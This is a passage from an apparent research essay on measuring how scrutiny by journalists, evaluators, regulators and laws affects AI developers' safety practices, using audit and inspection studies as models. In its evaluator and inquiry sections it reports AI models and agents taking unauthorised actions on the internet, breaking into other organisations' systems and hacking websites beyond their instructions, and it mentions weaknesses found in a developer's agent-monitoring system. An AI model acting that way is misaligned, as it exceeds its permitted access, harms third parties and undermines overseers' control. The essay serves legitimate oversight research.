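|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 9% |
| Developer B | 10 | 10 | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| Developer C | 0 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Developer D | 0 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 0% |

Coverage of C and D grew by 10%, so the researcher assumes that coverage of A and B would have grown by 10% as well. Then

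coverage lost = (expected articles − actual articles) ÷ expected articles

For A this is (55 − 50) ÷ 55, or 9%, and for B it is (22 − 11) ÷ 22, or 50%. The desk had written the same number of articles about both, but other outlets replaced about half of what A lost and none of what B lost. A study that treated both developers as equally affected would understate any effect at B. A raw count would have missed A's loss, because A's total stayed at 50.

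The researcher should use coverage from before the closure to decide which developers count as treated, preferably several years of it so that one scandal doesn't dominate. People who don't know which developers lost coverage should decide which articles are original. The researcher should also check that the closed outlet covered the relevant subject. Matherly and Greenwood searched 50 of the closed newspapers in their study and found that about 1.1% of articles mentioned corruption, compared with 0.4% at other papers. For an AI desk, the equivalent would be the share of its articles about testing, security or broken safety promises, rather than funding and product launches.

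Article counts also depend on the developer's conduct, not just on journalists' attention. If B became careless after the desk closed, the remaining reporters would have more to write about, and its coverage might recover to 22 articles. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that no shock had occurred. Counting the reporters who regularly cover each developer avoids most of this problem, at least in the first few months, before editors have had time to reassign anyone. If B went from four regular reporters to two and stayed there, the researcher would still see the shock, however many articles the remaining two wrote.

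## Using changes in outside evaluators' access

Evaluators can test a model themselves and repeat the same test later, whereas journalists mostly learn about its faults from other people. A study of evaluators can therefore use a better measure of safety practice than a count of news stories. The study that has come closest to measuring how scrutiny affects AI companies used repeated tests in this way, but it examined facial analysis software rather than frontier models.

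### The companies that Gender Shades named

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their audit, Gender Shades, used portraits of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In December the researchers sent their results privately to the products' makers, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm behind Face++. They named the companies publicly in February 2018, and *The New York Times* ran a story.

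In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Darker-skinned women misclassified | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
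| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |

The detection effect can't explain these falls, because the auditors used the same photographs both times and had not given them to any company. The companies' own figures would have been less reliable. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but counted only the answers its product gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate almost five times as high.

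### What the missing measurements would have to be

Difference-in-differences needs four numbers, and this study has only three of them. The named companies' average error for darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. The unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in August 2018, but their average in May 2017 is unknown. If we call it x, then

extra fall at the named companies = (30.0 − 7.5) − (x − 26.9) = 49.4 − x

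The estimated effect would be zero only if Amazon and Kairos had misclassified 49.4% of darker-skinned women in 2017. This is very unlikely, because guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%. If their error rate had been 34.7%, as high as that of IBM, the worst of the three named companies, the extra fall in the named companies' error rate would still be about 15 points. If Amazon and Kairos hadn't changed at all, the extra fall would be 22.5 points.

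The case is weaker for the error rate across all faces. The named companies' rate fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and Amazon and Kairos averaged 7.6% in 2018. The effect would be zero if Amazon and Kairos had started at an average of 14.9%, which is not much worse than IBM's starting rate of 12.1%.

Even if we had the missing measurements, we wouldn't know that the audit caused the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the original three companies partly for their market share and influence, and such companies might have improved faster anyway. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Amazon is at least as large. But Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that police were using its product, and a company chosen because of bad publicity may have unusually weak practices, which would make the comparison overstate the audit's effect. Kairos, by contrast, had responded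 publicly to the first audit and may have improved its product because of it, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

It is also unclear whether private notice or public naming did more. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the newspaper story. Two weeks is very little time to retrain and release a product, so IBM probably started work before the story appeared, but it already knew that publication was coming. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. The fixes may also have improved the audited task without improving related ones.

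Future auditors could establish the missing baseline fairly easily. They could test ten companies, tell each one its results privately, and draw lots to decide which five to name first. A second test six months later would show how much public naming adds to the effect of telling companies privately. However, customers of the other five would have to wait six months to learn about known faults.

### When a factory pays its own auditor

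Buolamwini and Gebru used the products as any customer could, so they didn't need the companies' permission. Evaluators of frontier developers often need permission, and sometimes the developer also pays them. An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that this dependence matters a great deal.

The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The new system had four parts:

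1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Technicians went back and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the law.

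Factories under the new system also polluted less. Independent teams measured pollution at factories in both groups at the end of the experiment and found a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. A researcher who relied on the auditors' reports would have wrongly concluded that the new system increased pollution, because honest auditors reported more pollution even as the factories emitted less.

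Both groups of factories had auditors throughout, so a study that recorded only whether each factory had an outside audit would have treated the groups as identical. The evaluator's independence is therefore part of the treatment, and a researcher has to record whether an evaluation took place, who chose the evaluator, who paid it and who could block its report.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since the researchers introduced them together. It does suggest that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters, because auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one. The result may not fully apply to AI. A Gujarat factory's audit goes to a regulator that can close the factory, whereas few readers of an evaluator's report on an AI model have that kind of power. An effect of 0.21 is larger than most of those in the finance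 studies, but far below 1.2, the smallest effect that a comparison of six developers with six others could reliably detect.

### Who evaluates frontier developers

Researchers studying AI evaluators need a way to describe how much scrutiny each developer gets. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels as part of their plan for frontier AI auditing. In these audits, an independent organisation with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

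At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. Level 1 was the highest level reached in practice in January 2026. Level 2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

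The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, so they are only a rough guide to how closely a developer feels watched. Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate requirement. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to use standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Governments do some of the evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and in August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

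METR has had some of the deepest access of any private evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which it assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The other eight developers with published safety frameworks did not take part.

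Coverage is uneven even among the four participants. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports or internal monitoring, three of OpenAI's, and none devoted to any other developer. As part of the work on OpenAI, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new ones.

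Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture, which it chose as an evaluator in September, for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

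This is close to the old system in Gujarat, where the factory chose and paid the auditor. This doesn't mean Accenture will misreport what it finds, but a researcher shouldn't assume that a month of Accenture's work has the same effect on a developer as a month of METR's. If Anthropic later paid Accenture through a common pool while Accenture's access stayed the same, the change would help isolate the effect of independence.

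### Three sets of terms at one company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

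METR published at least three other pieces on Anthropic within the next three weeks, and two of them show how much the terms could vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August about the risks of its own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

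| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review published on 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Assessment published on 5 November | Test scores of unreleased models, training data such as internal metrics, and interviews with staff | Any non-public information |
| Access announced on 15 October | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Information in preset sensitive categories |

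Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, even though it had the right to block the whole document. In the November assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, probably because the November team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The number of redactions therefore partly measures how much access the evaluator had. It is a poor measure of independence on its own, since it would make the October review look more independent than the November assessment.

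METR did have the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Scrutiny can affect a developer through investors and legislators, who can respond to METR's overall conclusion but can't easily check it. That conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. On 27 November the chair of a committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report, saying it could help competitors, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

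### Why an invitation makes a poor shock

Selection bias is the main problem with treating 15 October 2026 as the start of a natural experiment, with Anthropic as the treated developer and the others as the comparison group. Anthropic chose to let the evaluators in and may already have been improving for other reasons.

The invitation also came after Anthropic disclosed, on 30 July, three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. A month later it described changes to its security and said it planned to have METR carry out an independent review. Anthropic would probably have made some of those changes without METR.

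The starting date is also unclear. METR had already spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in the spring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's access for the November assessment began on 12 August, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic was therefore already under closer scrutiny by October, and comparing the months just before and after the announcement would miss any earlier improvement.

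OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because METR was working there too. According to Anthropic's announcement, companies pledged in an accord with the White House to work with independent evaluators, so other developers may soon have the same problem. Several other events that autumn could also have changed how developers behaved.

METR's access may still have had an effect. In May 2026 METR published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) explains that it expected Anthropic to change the public report as the second version anticipated. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This looks like a correction to a document after outside review, but we don't know whether Anthropic tested its models any differently.

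A better example came from the July incidents. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' test runs. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

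The fourth incident is a clear case of the detection effect. It happened in January, so the August preparations for METR can't have caused it, but the number of recorded incidents still rose from three to four. The wider search, however, was a real change in Anthropic's behavior. The preparations probably helped cause it, since the company found the gap through them. But Anthropic might have noticed the gap later on its own, and we can't estimate from a single episode how often outside review has this effect.

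### Changes that developers don't choose

Evaluators sometimes gain or lose access, staff or time for reasons unrelated to a particular developer. These changes are less common than invitations, but they make better natural experiments.

Limits on evaluators' capacity are the most promising source of natural experiments. Suppose an evaluator has twelve testers, three for each of four developers, and sends six of them to work inside developer A. The remaining six must cover the other three developers, so B, C and D each go from three testers to two because of a decision about A. The researcher could compare B, C and D with developers that the evaluator had never covered. The researcher would exclude A, because it invited the testers in.

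METR's move into Anthropic could have had this effect on the other developers it works with, but it may not have. METR had just raised a lot of money and could hire more people. Its staff have also said that developers' willingness to share access was a bigger constraint than METR's capacity. A researcher would first need to compare how many days METR spent on each developer before and after October, because there was no shock if the other developers lost no time.

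Funding changes can help researchers estimate the effect of scrutiny if they affect some subjects more than others. METR's $71 million may have increased scrutiny of several developers at once, which leaves few obvious developers to compare them with. But suppose a foundation stops paying for tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, while funding for tests of hacking ability continues. A researcher could compare how the same company's safety work changed in each subject. Anything that affected the whole company equally, such as a new chief executive, would cancel out. The comparison would fail if the foundation stopped paying because models had become safer, or if the developer moved staff from one subject to the other.

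A US government shutdown could interrupt CAISI's testing for a reason that no AI developer controls. The federal government shut down for about six weeks from 1 October 2025 because Congress had not agreed on a budget. CAISI's predecessor had announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so those two could be the treated developers. The researcher would have to confirm that CAISI stopped testing, because agencies can keep some staff at work during a shutdown, and that the UK's institute didn't do the tests instead. Even then, six weeks is too short for most developers to change how they test, and there were few major releases in that time. The shutdown could support a case study but is unlikely to support an estimate of the effect.

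Rushed release dates are easier to find but harder to use. If a developer gives evaluators three days with a model instead of three weeks, the evaluators will probably find fewer faults before release. But a developer racing to beat a rival will often cut its own testing too. Extra faults in the released model could then come from less outside evaluation or less internal testing, so the exclusion assumption fails.

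It would be safer to look for delays on the evaluator's side. Suppose a developer fixes its release date and agrees to a two-week test, but the evaluator has to postpone because another company's model arrived late. The delay would shorten the test without changing the developer's schedule. The researcher should check that the late model didn't come from a close rival, since its arrival could also put pressure on the developer to hurry. Afterwards, another team should run the same tests on all the released models, including those that had their full two weeks. This design would measure only correction. Developers in both groups expected an evaluation while building their models, so any deterrent effect would already have happened in both.

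Evaluators can also lose access because of their own problems. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. After a more serious breach, developers might suspend an evaluator's access for several months, and the researcher could compare them with developers that used other evaluators. Developers with strict security would probably suspend access sooner, so the researcher should count every developer the evaluator had been covering as treated, including those that didn't suspend access.

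A lottery would be better than any of these accidental changes. Developers could pay into a common pool, and an independent panel could draw lots to decide which of them gets a full evaluation first and which evaluator does it. Unlike the simple lottery for invitations, this would vary both the amount of scrutiny and who provides it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent, so the rules can still change.

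The baseline would have to be measured before the draw. METR's pilot in early 2026 offers a partial one, because METR put the same broad questions to four developers before the larger access at Anthropic began. Repeating the pilot with the same tests would at least supply the earlier measurements that Gender Shades lacked for Amazon and Kairos. Including some of the eight developers that METR left out or that declined to take part would be even more useful, because a first evaluation could still make the largest difference for them.

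## Using inquiries, inspections and legal thresholds

Regulators can examine a company without its invitation, and they often follow a fixed rule about whom to examine. Some inspect workplaces at random, and others publicise every fine above a certain size. Studies of these procedures provide some of the strongest evidence that scrutiny makes organisations safer. Most investigations of AI developers instead start after something has gone wrong.

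### Surprise visits

Safety inspectors usually go where people have been hurt or have complained, and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that statistical adjustment may not remove the resulting selection bias. But California's workplace safety agency also inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had no such inspection.

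Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, relative to the comparison workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the original's logarithmic scale, are 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for their cost. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers cut jobs, lost sales or closed more often.

Both outcomes came from insurance claims, which workers can file whether or not an inspector has visited. This limits the detection effect but may not remove it. If workers learned about their right to claim from a visit, the true fall in injuries was larger than 9.4%.

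The inspections were random, but the researchers didn't have a random comparison group. The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explains that they lacked the list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Some of these matched firms may also have been drawn, because inspectors had some discretion to skip a visit. The agency could have removed this doubt by keeping its lists. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, so a large bias is unlikely, but the department rated the evidence as moderate.

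Hospital inspections show how briefly an effect can last. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers older and disabled patients on Medicare, a public insurance programme, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compares patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

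Of the patients admitted during visits, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), equivalent to about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in visit weeks. When the researchers shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. The fall was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

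Mortality rose again once the surveyors had left. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares this to traffic slowing when drivers see a police officer. What the staff did differently is unclear, because the study found no significant change in infections or its other measures of patient safety. In California, by contrast, the improvement showed up in annual claims, so it must have outlasted the visit. An AI developer might also test more carefully while evaluators are in the building, so a researcher should keep measuring after the evaluators leave.

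Inspection doesn't always help. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant improvement in safety or effectiveness after hospitals gained accreditation, and deaths in hospital may have increased. Any increase may be because accredited hospitals started to receive sicker patients, although deaths from heart attacks, which are severe cases anyway, also rose.

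### One press release and many workplaces

In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began sending press releases about its larger fines to local news outlets and trade publications. The cut-off was $40,000 to $45,000, depending on the region, according to the American Economic Association. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this cut-off to estimate how publicity affects other employers.

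A workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but it is far more likely to appear in the local paper. A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below such a threshold. It works only if nobody can choose which side to be on. OSHA hadn't announced its policy, so employers had little reason to argue a fine down to $39,000. Workplaces on either side of the threshold also had similar records of past inspections and violations.

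Johnson looked at what happened over the next three years at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the one that OSHA had fined. OSHA didn't follow its rule strictly, and a fine above the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found an average of 0.40 fewer violations per visit at the neighbours of workplaces above the line. The effect of the press release itself is therefore

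0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

compared with an average of 2.3, which is a fall of about 73%. The effect was smaller over longer distances, at 0.66 fewer violations within 50 kilometres, but that area contains many more workplaces. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve what one press release did. With spillovers this large, a researcher who had used the neighbours as a comparison group would have subtracted most of the effect.

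The data on these violations come from inspectors' records, which could exaggerate the effect of publicity. If publicity led the most dangerous workplaces to improve enough to avoid serious accidents, inspectors would visit them less often, and the workplaces they still visited would look safer on average than the whole group. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had scheduled itself, excluding those that followed an accident or a complaint. Publicity reduced fines by about 43% in the scheduled inspections and 45% in all inspections. The similarity suggests that this bias is small, although the 43% estimate is imprecise.

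Employers seem to have feared their workers more than they feared OSHA. Where unions were common, a press release about one workplace reduced violations within ten kilometres by 1.77 per inspection, but where unions were rare it had no measurable effect. Employers learning about OSHA's priorities can't fully explain the improvement, because neighbouring workplaces also complied better with rules that the publicised workplace hadn't broken. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but an engineer who is hard to replace and threatens to resign may have similar bargaining power.

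Publicity can also fail to change behaviour. Since 2011 the US Department of Education has published lists of the colleges whose prices rose fastest. In *Name and Shame*, Baker compared colleges just inside and just outside the top 5% and found no consistent effect on prices or enrolment. The lists carried no penalty, whereas OSHA's press releases announced fines that nearby workplaces with the same hazards might also face.

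### Mine records that investors started to read

Mining companies in the United States must report injuries to a safety regulator, which publishes the records online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeat their safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what these reports must include, such as violations, proposed fines and deaths. The companies must also file a separate notice after an "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues when miners are at immediate risk.

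Dodd-Frank's reporting requirement for mine owners revealed almost nothing new, so it is a rare chance to study the effect of attention alone. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes how Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to file the reports with mines whose owners did not. In the first group, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the second.

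The fall in injuries is unlikely to be just the result of companies reporting fewer of them. Citations, which inspectors write, fell by nearly as much. Productivity also fell, by 0.9%, as we would expect if miners were taking more time over safety.

Investors reacted more strongly to a danger order when it appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the regulator's website, even though they could already have looked it up there. The median fall in the company's share price was 1.4 percentage points larger than for orders that appeared only on the website, and mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much.

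The law's timing weakens this evidence. An explosion at a listed company's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law. Listed mine owners might have improved safety after such a disaster even without the new reporting rules.

An equivalent study of AI would need reliable public records, and few exist. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of AI incidents. If developers first had to report serious incidents to a public register, and listed developers later had to copy those reports into their financial filings, a researcher could compare listed developers with private ones.

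### Inquiries that follow an incident

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders themselves carried no threat of a penalty (FTC, 2025).

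Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Seven weeks after the FTC's announcement, the company said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the change to drive away about 10% of the company's 20 million users. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the restriction as taking effect on the promised date.

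In its statement, the company cited news reports and regulators' questions as reasons for the change. But its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, also said it would eventually have made the change anyway, according to The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). Both can be true. If the company would otherwise have acted a year later, scrutiny brought the protection of children forward by a year.

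Even then, we couldn't say how much of that year was due to the FTC. Several families had sued the company, and two US senators announced a bill on AI companions the day before the decision. Character.AI had also acted before the FTC got involved. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors in October 2024, on the day the family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued it.

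Developers that got no order from the FTC are a poor comparison group because the FTC picked companies whose chatbots many teenagers used, and those companies also faced more lawsuits and press criticism.

The state lawsuits against OpenAI show how hard it can be to date the start of scrutiny. Florida sued the company in June 2026. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls, and on 14 October eight more states sued, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. If a researcher chose October as the start, the new product would fall in the "before" period and the study might find no improvement. Choosing June would credit Florida's lawsuit with a product that OpenAI may already have been building, when the company was also facing dozens of private lawsuits.

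Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to protections it had already built. Levy also reports that Meta agreed in August to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, then quickly urged its competitors to do the same. A company that has accepted a costly duty has a commercial reason to want its rivals to accept it too. Legal action against one company can therefore put pressure on others that no regulator has approached.

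The lawsuits ask courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and some seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If the states win, the effect of scrutiny will be even harder to isolate, because court-ordered changes would provide little evidence of how developers respond to being watched.

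The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies has the same weaknesses. The agency confirmed it on 30 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked external websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), so the companies may have known about it and responded long before the public learned of it. The news also came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026), which could have changed their conduct as well.

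Most of these incidents came to light because developers disclosed them, so a less open developer might have escaped investigation. Conduct also tends to return to normal after an unusually bad spell, so a developer may improve after an inquiry even if the inquiry had no effect.

### Duties that start on a fixed date

A law that applies to every developer above a certain size takes effect on the same day for all of them, regardless of their recent conduct. This makes such a law much closer to a natural experiment than an inquiry is. Four laws now apply to frontier developers or soon will.

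| Law | Start | Threshold | Scrutiny it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10^25 training operations | Reports to the EU's AI Office on risks and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 training operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue the previous year | Published safety framework from the larger developers, and incident reports within 15 days |
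| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits |

The differences between the laws are more useful to a researcher than their similarities. A developer whose largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train came under the EU's strictest rules in 2025 but not under California's SB 53 in 2026. Such developers could serve as a comparison group for SB 53 if their practices had been changing in parallel with those of the developers it covers.

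New York's law will probably be a weak shock. California already requires the large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so the main change for them in January 2027 is a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois's audits will add much more. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes them in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first annual audits that any US state has required of large frontier developers.

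Developers can respond to a law before the date it takes effect. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months before it took effect. Zhu found that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main safety framework, has a list of changes going back to December 2025. In it, Anthropic promises to explain any material update within 30 days, in almost the same words as the law. A "before" score measured in December would therefore already include part of Anthropic's response.

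An earlier baseline helps, but developers may start preparing as soon as a bill looks likely to pass. An unexpected decision would give a clearer date for when their expectations changed. For example, if a court suspended the audit requirement a month before the first audits, developers would already have prepared, and the researcher could see whether they kept up the extra work.

These laws also do more than add scrutiny, which makes the exclusion assumption less plausible. SB 53, for example, lets the state fine large developers that break their own published frameworks. A developer might respond by testing more, or by making fewer commitments that it could be fined for breaking.

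Much of the best outcome data will remain confidential. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. California also keeps individual incident reports out of its public records. Regulators could give independent researchers confidential access to these reports.

### Too few companies near the line

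Johnson's method would probably be hard to apply to the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. It would compare, for example, a developer with revenue of $510 million, which has stricter duties, with one at $490 million that is otherwise likely to be similar. Johnson had 1,186 inspections with fines within $10,000 of the cut-off, but only a handful of the developers with published safety frameworks could have revenue near $500 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each take in more than $100 billion a year, over 200 times the threshold.

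An invented example shows how fragile the estimate would be. Suppose only four developers have revenue reasonably close to the line.

| Invented figures | Revenue | Practice score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer E | $300 million | 50 |
| Developer F | $450 million | 56 |
| Developer G | $600 million | 61 |
| Developer H | $900 million | 58 |

The researcher draws one straight line through the two developers below the threshold and another through the two above it, then extends both to $500 million. The first line reaches 58 and the second reaches 62, so the stricter duties appear to raise practice by four points. If F had scored 59 instead of 56, the first line would also reach 62 and the estimated effect would be zero. A line always fits two points perfectly, so the researcher cannot tell from the data how far off the estimate might be.

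Widening the revenue range would bring in more companies, but they would no longer be similar enough for a useful comparison. A developer with $100 billion in revenue has different products, staff and customers from one with $300 million, as well as different legal duties. Even a perfect estimate at the threshold would apply only to companies of about that size, and most of the policy debate is about much larger ones.

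Thresholds in AI law are also public, unlike OSHA's, so developers can try to stay below them. A developer could stop training a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, or use a more efficient method to get a similar model with less computation. Avoiding the revenue threshold by moving sales to another company in the same group is harder, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. But a developer close to that threshold could delay a contract until January to avoid another year of duties.

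Researchers normally look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many cases fall just below the legal threshold. With only a dozen developers, two just below the threshold might be avoiding the law or might be there by coincidence. Internal emails or planning documents would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. Avoidance can also change test results directly. If a developer stays below the threshold by training a smaller model, that model may have fewer dangerous abilities and could do better on the tests even if the developer is no more careful.

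### Drawing lots for audits

Regulators could solve much of this problem by deciding the order of audits at random. Illinois will require large developers to have an audit every year from 2028, so none of them can serve as an unaudited comparison group for long. But auditors can't examine every company at once. If the state set the audit dates by lot, the developers whose audits came later would show what happens without one. Suppose the law covers eight developers:

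1. The state fixes the list of eligible developers before the draw and keeps it, which California's workplace agency failed to do. An independent team measures safety practice at all eight.
2. The state draws lots to give four developers an audit in the first quarter and four an audit in the last.
3. In September, before the second group's audits begin, the team repeats its measurements without knowing which developers have had theirs.
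4. The researchers compare the groups as drawn, even if some audits happen late. Levine and colleagues did something similar by counting a firm as inspected once an inspector had attempted the visit.

This design would estimate the difference between having had an audit and expecting one soon. Developers in the second group would probably start preparing before September, which would make the estimate too small. The state could reduce this bias by telling each developer its audit date only a week or two in advance.

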